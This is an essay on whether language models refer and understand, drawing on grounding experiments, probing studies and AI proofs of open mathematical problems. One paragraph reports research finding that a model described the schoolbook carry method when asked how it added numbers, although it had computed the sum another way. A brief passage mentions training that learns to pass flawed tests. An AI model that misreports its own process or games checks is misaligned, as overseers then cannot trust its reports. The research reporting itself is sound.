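Information alone is not enough for meaning, because smoke carries information about fire without being about fire. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, an encyclopedia article, gives another example, in which a blow to the head might cause the same inner state that dogs usually cause. We don't want that state to mean "blow to the head". A function helps to separate what a state means from the other things that can cause it. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because they do. Unlike smoke, such a neuron can fail at its function,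 as it does when it fires and there is no edge.

A text-only model gets its information through people, just as most of us learn about enriched uranium from others. Mollo and Millière attribute the function mainly to training on human feedback. The model produces several answers to a question, people rank them by standards that include truthfulness, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. Further training then adjusts the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Suppose a state inside the model distinguishes capitals from largest cities. Answers that draw on it tend to rank higher, so training strengthens it. The state survives because it carries information about capitals. If it later contributes to the answer "Sydney" when the model is asked for Australia's capital, it has misrepresented something.

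One obvious worry is that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model trained on their ratings gets its connection to the world from them. He contrasts it with a frog, whose ancestors survived because they caught real flies. But frogs also snap at pellets. Evolution favoured a response to small dark moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies, and philosophers still argue about whether the frog's state represents flies, food or small dark moving things. Both the frog and the model have been shaped by a stand-in for what we would like their states to be about. The raters' beliefs are a worse stand-in, since the raters may all share the same mistake.

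Training on results that a machine can check removes some of this problem, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. But people can still write bad tests, and training then favours states that track how to pass them. Mollo and Millière also suggest in the 2026 post that the contents of a model's states may be partly "alien", following features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. So even if a state has the function of tracking something, we can't assume that it is the thing we would have named.

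*Meaning and understanding in large language models* raises the question of what success here would achieve if it isn't evidence of understanding. Mollo and Millière accept that success wouldn't show understanding, and point out that edge-detecting neurons don't understand edges. But reference without understanding would still matter to the dispute with Floridi, who holds that a model's output is only a string until a reader gives it meaning.

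Their account has the odd consequence that some text-only models refer while some models that process images or control robots don't. CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned to match photographs with their captions, but in 2023 they found no training goal that would make CLIP's states about the world. SayCan connected a language model to a robot. The model broke "bring me an apple" into steps such as "find an apple", and other software moved the robot. On their account, the robot's body contributed nothing to what the model's states were about, because nobody had trained the model on whether the apple arrived. They do accept that an agent in a simulated room learned to refer. It was told "This is a dax" when it looked at an object, and training rewarded it for later picking up the dax.

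The verdict on SayCan seems right, but the one on CLIP seems too harsh. Mollo and Millière think that a model trained only to predict moves in a board game may acquire the function of tracking the board, because that is the most efficient way to predict moves. By the same reasoning, CLIP may acquire the function of tracking whether there is a dog in a photograph, because that is an efficient way to match the photograph with "my dog on the beach".

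### Measuring the connection between a word and a scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for such a connection inside small networks. They used transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on the scene, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave "book" in the notes and "book" in speech separate index numbers, so the network had no built-in link between the two. They then trained networks from scratch on ordinary next-token prediction, repeating each experiment five times with different random starting points.

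They tested 100 nouns in ten contexts each. In one context, a note says that the child asked for a new book and the child then says "I love this", after which the network has to predict the spoken word "book". The researchers compared this with the same speech after a note about a toy or one of the other nouns. Their measure of grounding is the average, over contexts and substitutes, of

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spoken “book”}\mid\text{book in the scene})}{P(\text{spoken “book”}\mid\text{something else in the scene})}$$

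For example, if the probability were 0.02 with the book and 0.005 with the toy, that pair would contribute $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A network that did not use the scene would score around zero.

The score rose during training in transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It hardly rose in the LSTM, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a running summary. Memorising which scene words and spoken words turn up together can't fully explain the gains if it only means counting pairings. Early in training, the words with the most such pairings gained the most, but this relationship then weakened while the gains kept growing. Subtler statistics could still explain the gains, which is consistent with the claim that grounding can come from statistical learning.

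Wu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. Each layer runs several attention comparisons side by side, called heads. In some heads, at least 30% of the measured influence ran from the scene word to the position just before the predicted word. After 20,000 training steps, a 12-layer transformer had about seven of these on average. The researchers switched them off and measured the surprisal of the correct word, which is another name for the loss:

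| 12-layer transformer | Average surprisal of the correct word |
|---|---|
| All heads working | 4.77 |
| Scene-to-word heads off | 5.62 |
| Same number of random heads off | 4.76 |

If the researchers used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right word fell from about 0.85% to 0.36%. The heads therefore carried information that the network used.

In another version, photographs replaced the notes. An image network that had never been trained on text converted each photograph into vectors, and for the mismatched cases an image generator painted over the object. The gain was smaller than with the notes but also grew with training. Switching off the heads that drew mainly on the object's part of the picture raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. Wu and colleagues found similar-looking heads in LLaVA, a full-sized model that takes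 images, but they did not systematically test the effect of removing them.

These results fit Mollo and Millière's account rather well. The heads carry information about the scene, and training strengthened them because that information helped. They could also misrepresent it, for instance by making "book" more likely when the picture shows a box.

### Is a camera image just more text?

Floridi and colleagues discuss this experiment and call the result a more layered way of circumventing the grounding problem. They argue that a model that connects "Paris" with a cluster of pixels has learned a pattern between two sets of representations. They treat sensor readings and tool outputs the same way. In their view, all of these inputs give the model more content to work from but no more contact with the world.

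This seems right for the transcripts. People wrote the scene notes in words, and Wu and colleagues say that this part of their work can be seen as a study of how networks connect symbols with each other. Photographs are a harder case, and a robot's live camera is harder still. Floridi and colleagues define the store as meaningful text written by people, and the model's meaning as borrowed from those people. But nobody wrote or interpreted the image that reaches the robot when a cup falls off the table, so there is no one to borrow meaning from. A programmer chose the wording of an error message long ago, but even then, whether the message appears now depends on what this program just did.

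Their own account of grounding also includes a reliable channel of information from the world to a representation, which a working camera provides. They say that a system with its own causal connections to a limited part of the world would have a partial solution, and mention robots and image models as examples. They then withdraw the concession because such systems still process digital representations.

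A good deal depends on what "representation" means. Sprevak and Fallon warn in *Intro to the Symposium* that our grasp of the term comes from things like maps, diagrams and writing, and that applying assumptions about these to states inside brains or AI systems causes trouble. A holiday photograph of Paris is a representation in the everyday sense, because someone took it to show somebody something. The signal from a robot's camera is a representation only in the sense that it carries information the robot uses.

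In that sense, the retina produces representations too. It converts light into nerve impulses, which are all the brain receives from the eye. If working on an encoded signal rules out contact with the world, people have no contact with it either. Floridi and colleagues need to identify some other difference between a person and a robot.

### What could separate an eye from a camera?

They mostly appeal to experience, which can mean two things. In their formalism, experience links a person's state of uncertainty to the possible worlds compatible with it. Someone unsure whether snow is white or grey can look, and be left with only the worlds in which it is white. A robot with a camera could do this. In a second, richer sense, experience includes what it is like to feel the cold. Nobody knows how brains produce that, so whether a machine could have it remains open. But it isn't clear why a state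 would need it in order to be about snow. On the usual view, edge-detecting neurons are about edges, and they presumably have no experience. Cojocariu defines grounding to include felt experience, and concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that is extremely good with words. This follows from his definition, but by the same reasoning, a conversation couldn't show that another person is grounded.

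Bodily need is a more promising difference. The frog goes hungry if it misses, while a network that mislabels a photograph loses nothing. A robot could have something a bit like hunger if it had to find its own charger and engineers kept only the control programs that succeeded. Barandiaran and Almendros would go further and require a system that builds and maintains itself. Nothing seems to rule out such a machine in principle, though it would have little in common with a chatbot. Need helps to explain why flies *matter* to the frog, but it does less to explain how a state can be about flies, since people can learn the names of Jupiter's moons even when no bodily need depends on getting them right.

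Machines can already act continuously to some extent. A person who isn't sure what she is looking at moves her head, and what she sees next depends on how she moved. A network that learns from a fixed collection of photographs cannot do this, and neither can the sensorigraph network, but a robot can push a cup and see where it goes. According to Mollo and Millière, training on robot data can select inner states because they help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result. Floridi and colleagues grant that the match between language and action improved in limited domains when Carta and colleagues (2023) trained language models through immediate feedback on their actions in an interactive environment.

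They also argue that repeating ungrounded steps does not add up to grounding. This argument depends on each step being ungrounded, which their opponents deny. It is harder to settle which system acquires the connection. When a coding agent finds that its program has failed, the record of the failure may be in a log outside the network, while the network's weights stay the same. Mollo and Millière leave open whether the content then belongs to the model, to a part of the surrounding software or to the whole arrangement over time.

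Better senses, however, don't bring a machine closer to social accountability. To be accountable in roughly Brandom's sense, a machine would at least need to remember its claims, respond to challenges and change its conduct when shown to be wrong. Engineers could supply the memory and perhaps the changes in conduct, but other people would also have to treat the machine as the one responsible. Floridi and colleagues would still say that only a conscious agent can have that status.

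However, accountability can't be what first connects a creature to the world, because Floridi grants dogs and birds some meaning, and nobody expects a bird to justify its alarm call. Accountability has more to do with what it takes to make a claim and stand by it. A camera over the card table could show a model whether Anna's eye was watering, making its reading of the wink more likely to be right, but the camera wouldn't give her partner anyone to hold accountable if the reading was wrong.

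## What do experiments show about what the models grasp?

Part of Floridi's case is a claim about what happens inside a language model. Researchers can test this part because they can read every number inside a trained network, change some of them and run the same input again. Floridi and colleagues write that a language model works without "reference to an external world model", driven only by correlations in data. They also mention researchers who think models build their own world model during training.

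### A board that no one described

The best-known test used the game of Othello, in which two players take turns to place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the discs already on the board. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", with no board, rules or colours. After training, about 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers also removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible. The network still did almost as well on those games, so it can't simply have memorised games.

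To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's inner vectors, without changing the network itself. For a single square, the simplest kind computes

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{k}\,(w_k\cdot x+b_k)$$

where $x$ is the network's vector after some moves and $k$ is black, white or empty. The researchers adjust $w_k$ and $b_k$ on games where they know the true position, then test the probe on other games.

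This simple probe got about 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong, against about 26% on an untrained network. This comparison tests whether the probe is working out the board from the moves by itself. An untrained network's vectors also contain the moves, in scrambled form, so a probe that could do this should have succeeded there too.

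The simple probe failed because researchers had used it to classify discs as black or white. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it worked very well when they used it to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, since the network may organise it in a way the researchers haven't thought of.

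A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Li and colleagues therefore edited the vectors until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue from there. If the network used this information about the board, its predictions should now fit the edited position. Measured against the legal moves in that position, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

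This is good evidence against the idea that such a network learns only which moves tend to follow which. The network built something like an internal board because that helps to predict moves. But the games had no players and no physical board. An Othello position consists entirely of relations that the rules define, so a network could track it perfectly without any connection to things outside the game. People who think meaning is conceptual role will find the experiment encouraging, but its results are also consistent with the view that meaning requires contact with the world.

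### Programs that the network never saw running

Bender and Koller asked whether a model trained on Java code could learn what the code does. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested a similar question with Karel, a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. They trained a transformer on about a million random programs, each preceded by examples of the grid before and after the program ran. The training text never gave the robot's position partway through a program. By the end of training, the transformer wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks.

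In the program "move, turn right, move", a robot that starts at (0, 0) facing north moves to (0, 1), turns to face east, and then moves to (1, 1). Jin and Rinard trained probes to recover these intermediate states from the network's vectors while it was writing a program. The probes became more accurate during the network's training, roughly in step with its ability to write correct programs. The probes could also predict, better than chance, where the robot would be after instructions the network had not yet written.

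Jin and Rinard tested whether the probes had themselves learned what "turn right" means and were interpreting a mere record of the instructions. They invented a version of Karel in which the instructions had different meanings. If "turn right" means "turn left", the same program ends at (−1, 1). They then trained new probes to read these alternative states from the same vectors. If the probes were doing the interpreting, the new ones should have done about as well as the originals. They did considerably worse, so the vectors evidently suited the original meanings.

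Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions rather than the network's inner states, so they have less evidence than Li and colleagues that the network used what the probes found. The network could also learn a good deal about what programs do from the grids in its training text. But those grids were described in text, and the network was trained only on prediction. The experiment therefore makes it hard to argue that training on form can teach a model only form, at least where the text includes examples of what the expressions do.

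### One "small" in three languages

Results from networks trained on games and toy programs may not apply to a commercial language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model and break its activity down into "features", which are patterns that respond to a recognisable theme such as smallness or the state of Texas.

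Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some features were specific to the language, but those for smallness and for opposites were largely the same in all three. When they replaced the smallness feature with one for heat, the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the question. When they replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, it gave a word for "little". The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

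The French word *petit* and its Chinese equivalent have no letters in common, so a shared feature must be more abstract than a record of one word's neighbours. But the feature could still summarise how people use words in three languages. As with the dictionaries that researchers extracted by aligning word vectors, agreement between languages doesn't establish that the feature is linked to small things.

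Another example is relevant to what Floridi and colleagues say about reasoning. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, in which one carries the 1. Its explanation matched what people write about addition rather than what it had done. So the sum came from a real calculation inside the network, while the account of that calculation was roughly what Floridi would expect. (People are also often wrong about how they reached an answer.)

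Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their readable network only approximates the model, so a diagram may omit some of what the model does. The replacement experiments are stronger evidence than the diagrams because the researchers made the replacements in the model itself.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether good predictions imply a good model of what lies behind them. They trained a transformer on the planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to estimate the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its estimates. The correct formula is Newton's:

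$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The formulas they recovered were nonsense, with sines and cosines that have no place in the law, and they changed with the sample of solar systems. If the network had predicted orbits by means of gravity, a few examples of forces should have been enough to bring the law out. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had learned shortcuts suited to the original task.

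They also applied their test to Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them a little further to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board tended to allow the same next moves as the right one. Such a network may contain enough information for a probe to recover the whole board, while most readily applying to a new task only the part it needed for predicting moves.

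This is a serious reason for caution about inferring understanding from accurate prediction. But Kepler also described the planets' orbits without Newton's law, and he understood something about them. The network did not need to represent force if it only had to predict positions. General language models are also trained on physics textbooks, so results from a network trained only on coordinates reveal little about their grasp of gravity.

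The experiments show that a network can represent more than the order of its tokens, and that those representations can affect what it writes. Researchers have to test how far they extend case by case. For the notes on Anna's card game, a probe might find a state that separates deliberate winks from involuntary blinks. If researchers reversed that state and the model's explanation changed to match, this would show that the model used the distinction, but not that the wink was deliberate or that the model grasped it as a person would.

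### Asking the same thing differently

Floridi's 2023 evidence was behavioural. He asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and it failed to work out that the answer must be Laura. Anyone who knows what the words mean can see this, however the question is phrased. A system that matches patterns should do well on questions that resemble its training text and badly when the format changes. Later models answer the Laura question easily, but they may have been trained on it or similar riddles, so researchers have designed tests that are harder to prepare for.

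In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points in the weakest models and by about 17 in OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. This looks like a learned habit of using every number in the question. Schoolchildren have the same habit, and people don't usually conclude from it that they don't understand the words in the problem.

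Marina Mancoridis and colleagues developed a more general version of the worry in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). An exam asks only a few questions about a concept, and it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Let $f^*$ be the correct way to apply the concept and $f$ the way that somebody actually applies it. A set of exam questions $S$ is good enough if, for every $f$ that a person might have,

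$$f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A model might pass the exam while misunderstanding the concept in ways no person would. The authors call this a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to apply concepts that they had defined correctly:

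| Task | Average potemkin rate |
|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 |
| Write an example | 0.40 |
| Edit a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 |

In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

A score of 0.55 here means that the models were wrong about 27% of the time. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the authors doubled the error rate on that task to make a score of 1 correspond to chance. An error rate of 27% is still high for models that gave correct definitions 94% of the time. But a text model receives tokens, not sounds, and English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation, so the mistake about rhyme may reflect what is missing from the input more than a strange concept of rhyme.

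Students, too, can often recite a definition that they can't apply. The results are a reason not to trust a model to find irony in an interview just because it can define "irony". They are weaker evidence that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. To show that, one would need to find that models' pattern of mistakes differs from that of people who gave the same definitions.

### When puzzles get longer

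*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025, attracted more attention. They chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, several pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. The other two involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

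The researchers compared models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer directly. The direct versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, neither solved any. Near that point the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit. Including the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a version of River Crossing that takes 11. The researchers suspected that River Crossing was rarer in the training data.

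Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a half-joking paper that lists Claude Opus as an author. He pointed out that River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the study had marked models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles. He also argued that writing out every move of a large Hanoi puzzle uses up the permitted length of an answer. When he asked models for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote a correct one.

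His second objection explains only part of the failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the problem of length by letting models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. The models still failed at around eight discs. But when River Crossing puzzles had solutions, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

A sharp drop to zero also sounds more revealing than it is. Hanoi with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so even a tiny error rate eventually ruins the answer. Suppose that a solver gets each move right with probability 0.999:

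| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The solver may have the correct method and still fail at 12 discs. The real models made mistakes earlier than this, so the calculation doesn't account for their mistakes. But it shows that a collapse can occur without any change in how the solver works.

No model in these studies is current at the end of 2026. The River Crossing collapse was never evidence about reasoning. The Hanoi limit was found in models from early 2025 that worked without tools, and a system that can write and run code can avoid it with a few lines. The exact error rates on the concept and kiwi tests are also out of date. Such tests are still worth running because success in one format doesn't guarantee success in another.

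Kempt and Lavie (2026) draw a more positive conclusion from reasoning models. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, they argue that the parrot label is outdated because these models write out intermediate steps, test them and correct themselves. Floridi and colleagues hold that asking a model to think step by step only makes it imitate the way people set out their reasoning. But writing intermediate steps also lets transformers solve strictly more kinds of problem, according to a mathematical result that Kempt and Lavie cite. They still expect the reasoning to be brittle, since they think the models lack grounding and common sense. They add that a model's output can be fundamentally different from human speech without being fundamentally worse.

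### Problems with no answer to copy

Open mathematical problems are the most demanding altered format, because the training text contains no solutions to them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Some 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Within a few days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech et al. consider normal for mathematics at this level. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing.

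OpenAI's results were part of a broader trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025, the main news had still been that OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Many of the new results concern prominent questions. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release covers 90 of the problems that AI models rank as the top 500 in mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which take more patience than insight to find.

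The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

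The October results are clearer evidence of what a model can do alone. Torres cites reporting that most of them came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he led the search from a simpler setting to the one that worked and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

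These proofs are very hard to reconcile with the claim that models succeed only on problems close to ones they have seen solved. Floridi and colleagues could say that the training text contained the methods, even if it didn't contain the solutions. That is probably true of many of the results, but mathematicians also learn their methods from others. If combining known methods into a new proof counts as pattern matching, then a system that matches patterns need not fail on new problems, and such failures were supposed to be the evidence that models are matching patterns.

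The proofs do not show that models have stopped being brittle. Brittleness is about how often a system goes wrong on ordinary tasks, and its best results are little evidence of that. A system could prove a great theorem and still subtract five kiwis from a total because they are small. OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, and a mathematician can discard those failures.

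### Solved, but by whom understood?

Many mathematicians had reservations. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them a "tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts will damage this process.

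In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain why producing a proof used to work as a proxy for understanding. A logical proof is a series of steps that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof also lets mathematicians see why the theorem is true and use the ideas elsewhere. The two went together because nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. De Toffoli and Duede wrote this after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They think AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and that a real solution needs both.

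This closely resembles what Floridi said about summaries of Dante. In both cases, something that used to be evidence of understanding can now be produced without it, or at least without any human understanding. The medallists complain that people may not learn anything from the proofs, which would be just as true if the model understood every line. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, comes closer to the question of whether the models themselves understand. He argues for keeping human understanding central, unless we are happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to the machines as well.

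Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". The proof evidently contained ideas that people could learn from, which makes it a good product in the same sense as an interpretation that readers find illuminating. But this doesn't settle whether anyone or anything grasped those ideas before the experts did.

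Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematical understanding has always changed with its tools. He notes that the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects one person to be able to understand every proof in full. However, each part of the classification had a human author who understood it when writing it. As a practical remedy, Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that mathematicians get academic credit for explanations that make an idea feel motivated, much as they now do for new proofs.

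### What a checker can check

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof before anyone understood it because a proof can be checked by its form. The rules allow "Q" to be derived from "P" and "if P then Q", whatever P and Q are about. Lean's rules are richer, but a program also applies them without using what the statements are about. Given enough time, Searle's man in the room could check all 17 million lines without knowing what a prime number is.

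Blind search could not find the proof. Even if a proof had only 100 steps and a choice of ten moves at each, there would be $10^{100}$ sequences to try, so something in the model must favour promising moves. A conceptual role theorist will say that this sensitivity to how mathematical ideas bear on each other is a large part of grasping them. That view is most plausible in mathematics, since a prime number has no smell or colour to perceive. Floridi can answer that this is one more case of acting without understanding. The proofs don't refute him, because his argument depends on the kind of system a language model is, not on how well it performs. But he can no longer cite its failures in mathematics as support.

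Even here, one step depended on meaning rather than form. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four checks. Three are mechanical: whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib (Lean's shared library of mathematics), and whether independent checking programs accept the proof. The fourth is whether that formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would pass the other three. For this check, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had read the statement carefully.

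In the Riemann case, people had to interpret only one short definition, which experts agree on, and a computer could do the rest. With Anna's wink, most of the work is interpretation. No rule leads from "she closed one eye" and "her partner then bid" to "she was signalling", since both could be true even if she just had dust in her eye. A researcher can look for more evidence, such as Anna's cards or her own account, but has to interpret that too. If a model offers ten readings of the wink and nine are wrong, no program will filter out the wrong ones.

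## What does interpreting a social action involve?

A researcher who interprets Anna's wink as a signal is doing on a small scale what sociologists do with interviews and anthropologists do with rituals. Sociologists and anthropologists have argued for more than a century about what such interpretation requires. Most of them weren't thinking about computers, so they didn't design their standards to include or exclude language models.

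### Five ways to close one eye

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber defines action as behaviour to which the person attaches a meaning, and calls it social when it takes account of what other people do. He compares an accidental collision between two cyclists to a natural event, but counts swerving to avoid each other, or trading insults afterwards, as social action. People who all open their umbrellas when a shower starts are acting, but not socially, because each is responding to the rain and not to the others. Social action can be invisible, since it includes deliberately doing nothing.

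Anna's wink is social action if she meant it for her partner, and mere behaviour if she had dust in her eye. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, made the wink a standard example. He took it from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who imagined several boys contracting their right eyelids in exactly the same way:

| What the boy is doing | What makes it that |
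|---|---|
| Twitching | He doesn't intend anything |
| Winking | He deliberately sends one friend a message, in a code they share, without the others noticing |
| Parodying a wink | He wants his friends to laugh at how clumsily another boy winked |
| Rehearsing the parody | He is alone at a mirror, checking that it will be funny |
| Faking a wink | He wants onlookers to believe in a conspiracy that doesn't exist |

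A film would show the same movement five times. The boys' actions also depend on each other. If the winker was faking, the parodist is mocking a fake wink, whether or not he knows it. Ryle called "He contracted his right eyelid" a thin description. A thick description includes the movement's meaning in its setting.

Although a language model works on form, it differs from the camera because it receives words, and "winked" is already a thick description. Whoever wrote "Anna winked" in the field notes had ruled out the dust and the twitch, so part of the interpretation is done before the model starts. Any mistake the note-taker made also carries over to the model, as it would to a colleague who read the same notes. Geertz thinks this is normal in research. He writes that what anthropologists call their data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what those people are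 up to.

In *La confusion des langues*, Descombes (1998) points out that Ryle and Geertz mean different things by thick description. For Ryle it is a description, so "Anna winked" reports what Anna did, much as "Anna sneezed" would. For Geertz it is an interpretation of material that is itself interpretation, more like a commentary on a text. Ryle's view seems right for a simple wink, which either happened or didn't, but it is harder to apply when the people involved disagree about what happened.

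### Making sense and being right

Weber distinguishes direct from explanatory understanding. We understand directly, by observation, that a man is chopping wood or aiming a gun at an animal. Explanatory understanding adds the motive. The woodcutter may be earning a wage, stocking up for winter, enjoying the exercise or working off a fit of rage. Seeing that Anna winked is direct understanding, while knowing that she wanted her partner to bid high is explanatory.

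An explanation of an action may make perfect sense and still be false. *Definition of Sociology* (Weber, 1994), a set of reprinted passages, gives several reasons for this. People hide their motives even from themselves, actions that look alike can have opposite motives, and someone with conflicting motives may not know which is stronger. Even a clear interpretation is therefore only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until someone compares it with the course of events.

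Weber therefore sets two requirements. An interpretation is adequate in meaning if its parts fit together in a way that we recognise as typical, given our habits of thought and feeling. It is causally adequate if experience shows that such actions tend to happen in this way. His example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. It makes sense that people would spend the coins worth less as metal and keep the better ones, and statistics show that the better coins do disappear from circulation. The law would be useless for understanding real behaviour if statistics didn't support it, and a pattern whose meaning we couldn't grasp would be only an "incomprehensible statistical probability", however precisely we could measure it.

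Suppose that someone watches Anna play 100 hands. She closes one eye in 20 of them, and in 18 of those she holds strong cards. In the other 80 hands she holds strong cards 20 times:

$$P(\text{strong}\mid\text{eye closes})=\tfrac{18}{20}=0.90,\qquad P(\text{strong}\mid\text{eye stays open})=\tfrac{20}{80}=0.25$$

This fits equally well whether she is signalling or her eyelid twitches when good cards excite her. To tell the two apart, the observer could compare hands in which her partner is watching with hands in which he has turned away. The movement should mostly stop when he isn't looking if it is a signal, but not if it is a twitch. Weber recommends this kind of comparison, between cases that are alike except for the motive in question. He admits that historians can rarely find such cases and often have to imagine what would have happened otherwise.

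By these standards, Floridi's contrast between working "statistically" and working "semantically" is too simple, because a sociologist has to do both. The statistics also have to be about the behavior being explained. A language model has learned what people tend to write about winks, which helps it propose an explanation that makes sense. But it hasn't learned how often Anna closes her eye when her partner isn't looking, unless somebody has recorded it.

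The philosopher Peter Winch thought that Weber gave statistics too much authority. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), he argued that statistics may give us reason to doubt an interpretation, but that we then need a better interpretation, not something different in kind. He added that a person could know how probable the various words of Chinese were without understanding Chinese, or even realising that it was a language. His example, which predates Searle's Chinese room by 22 years, sounds much like a description of a language model.

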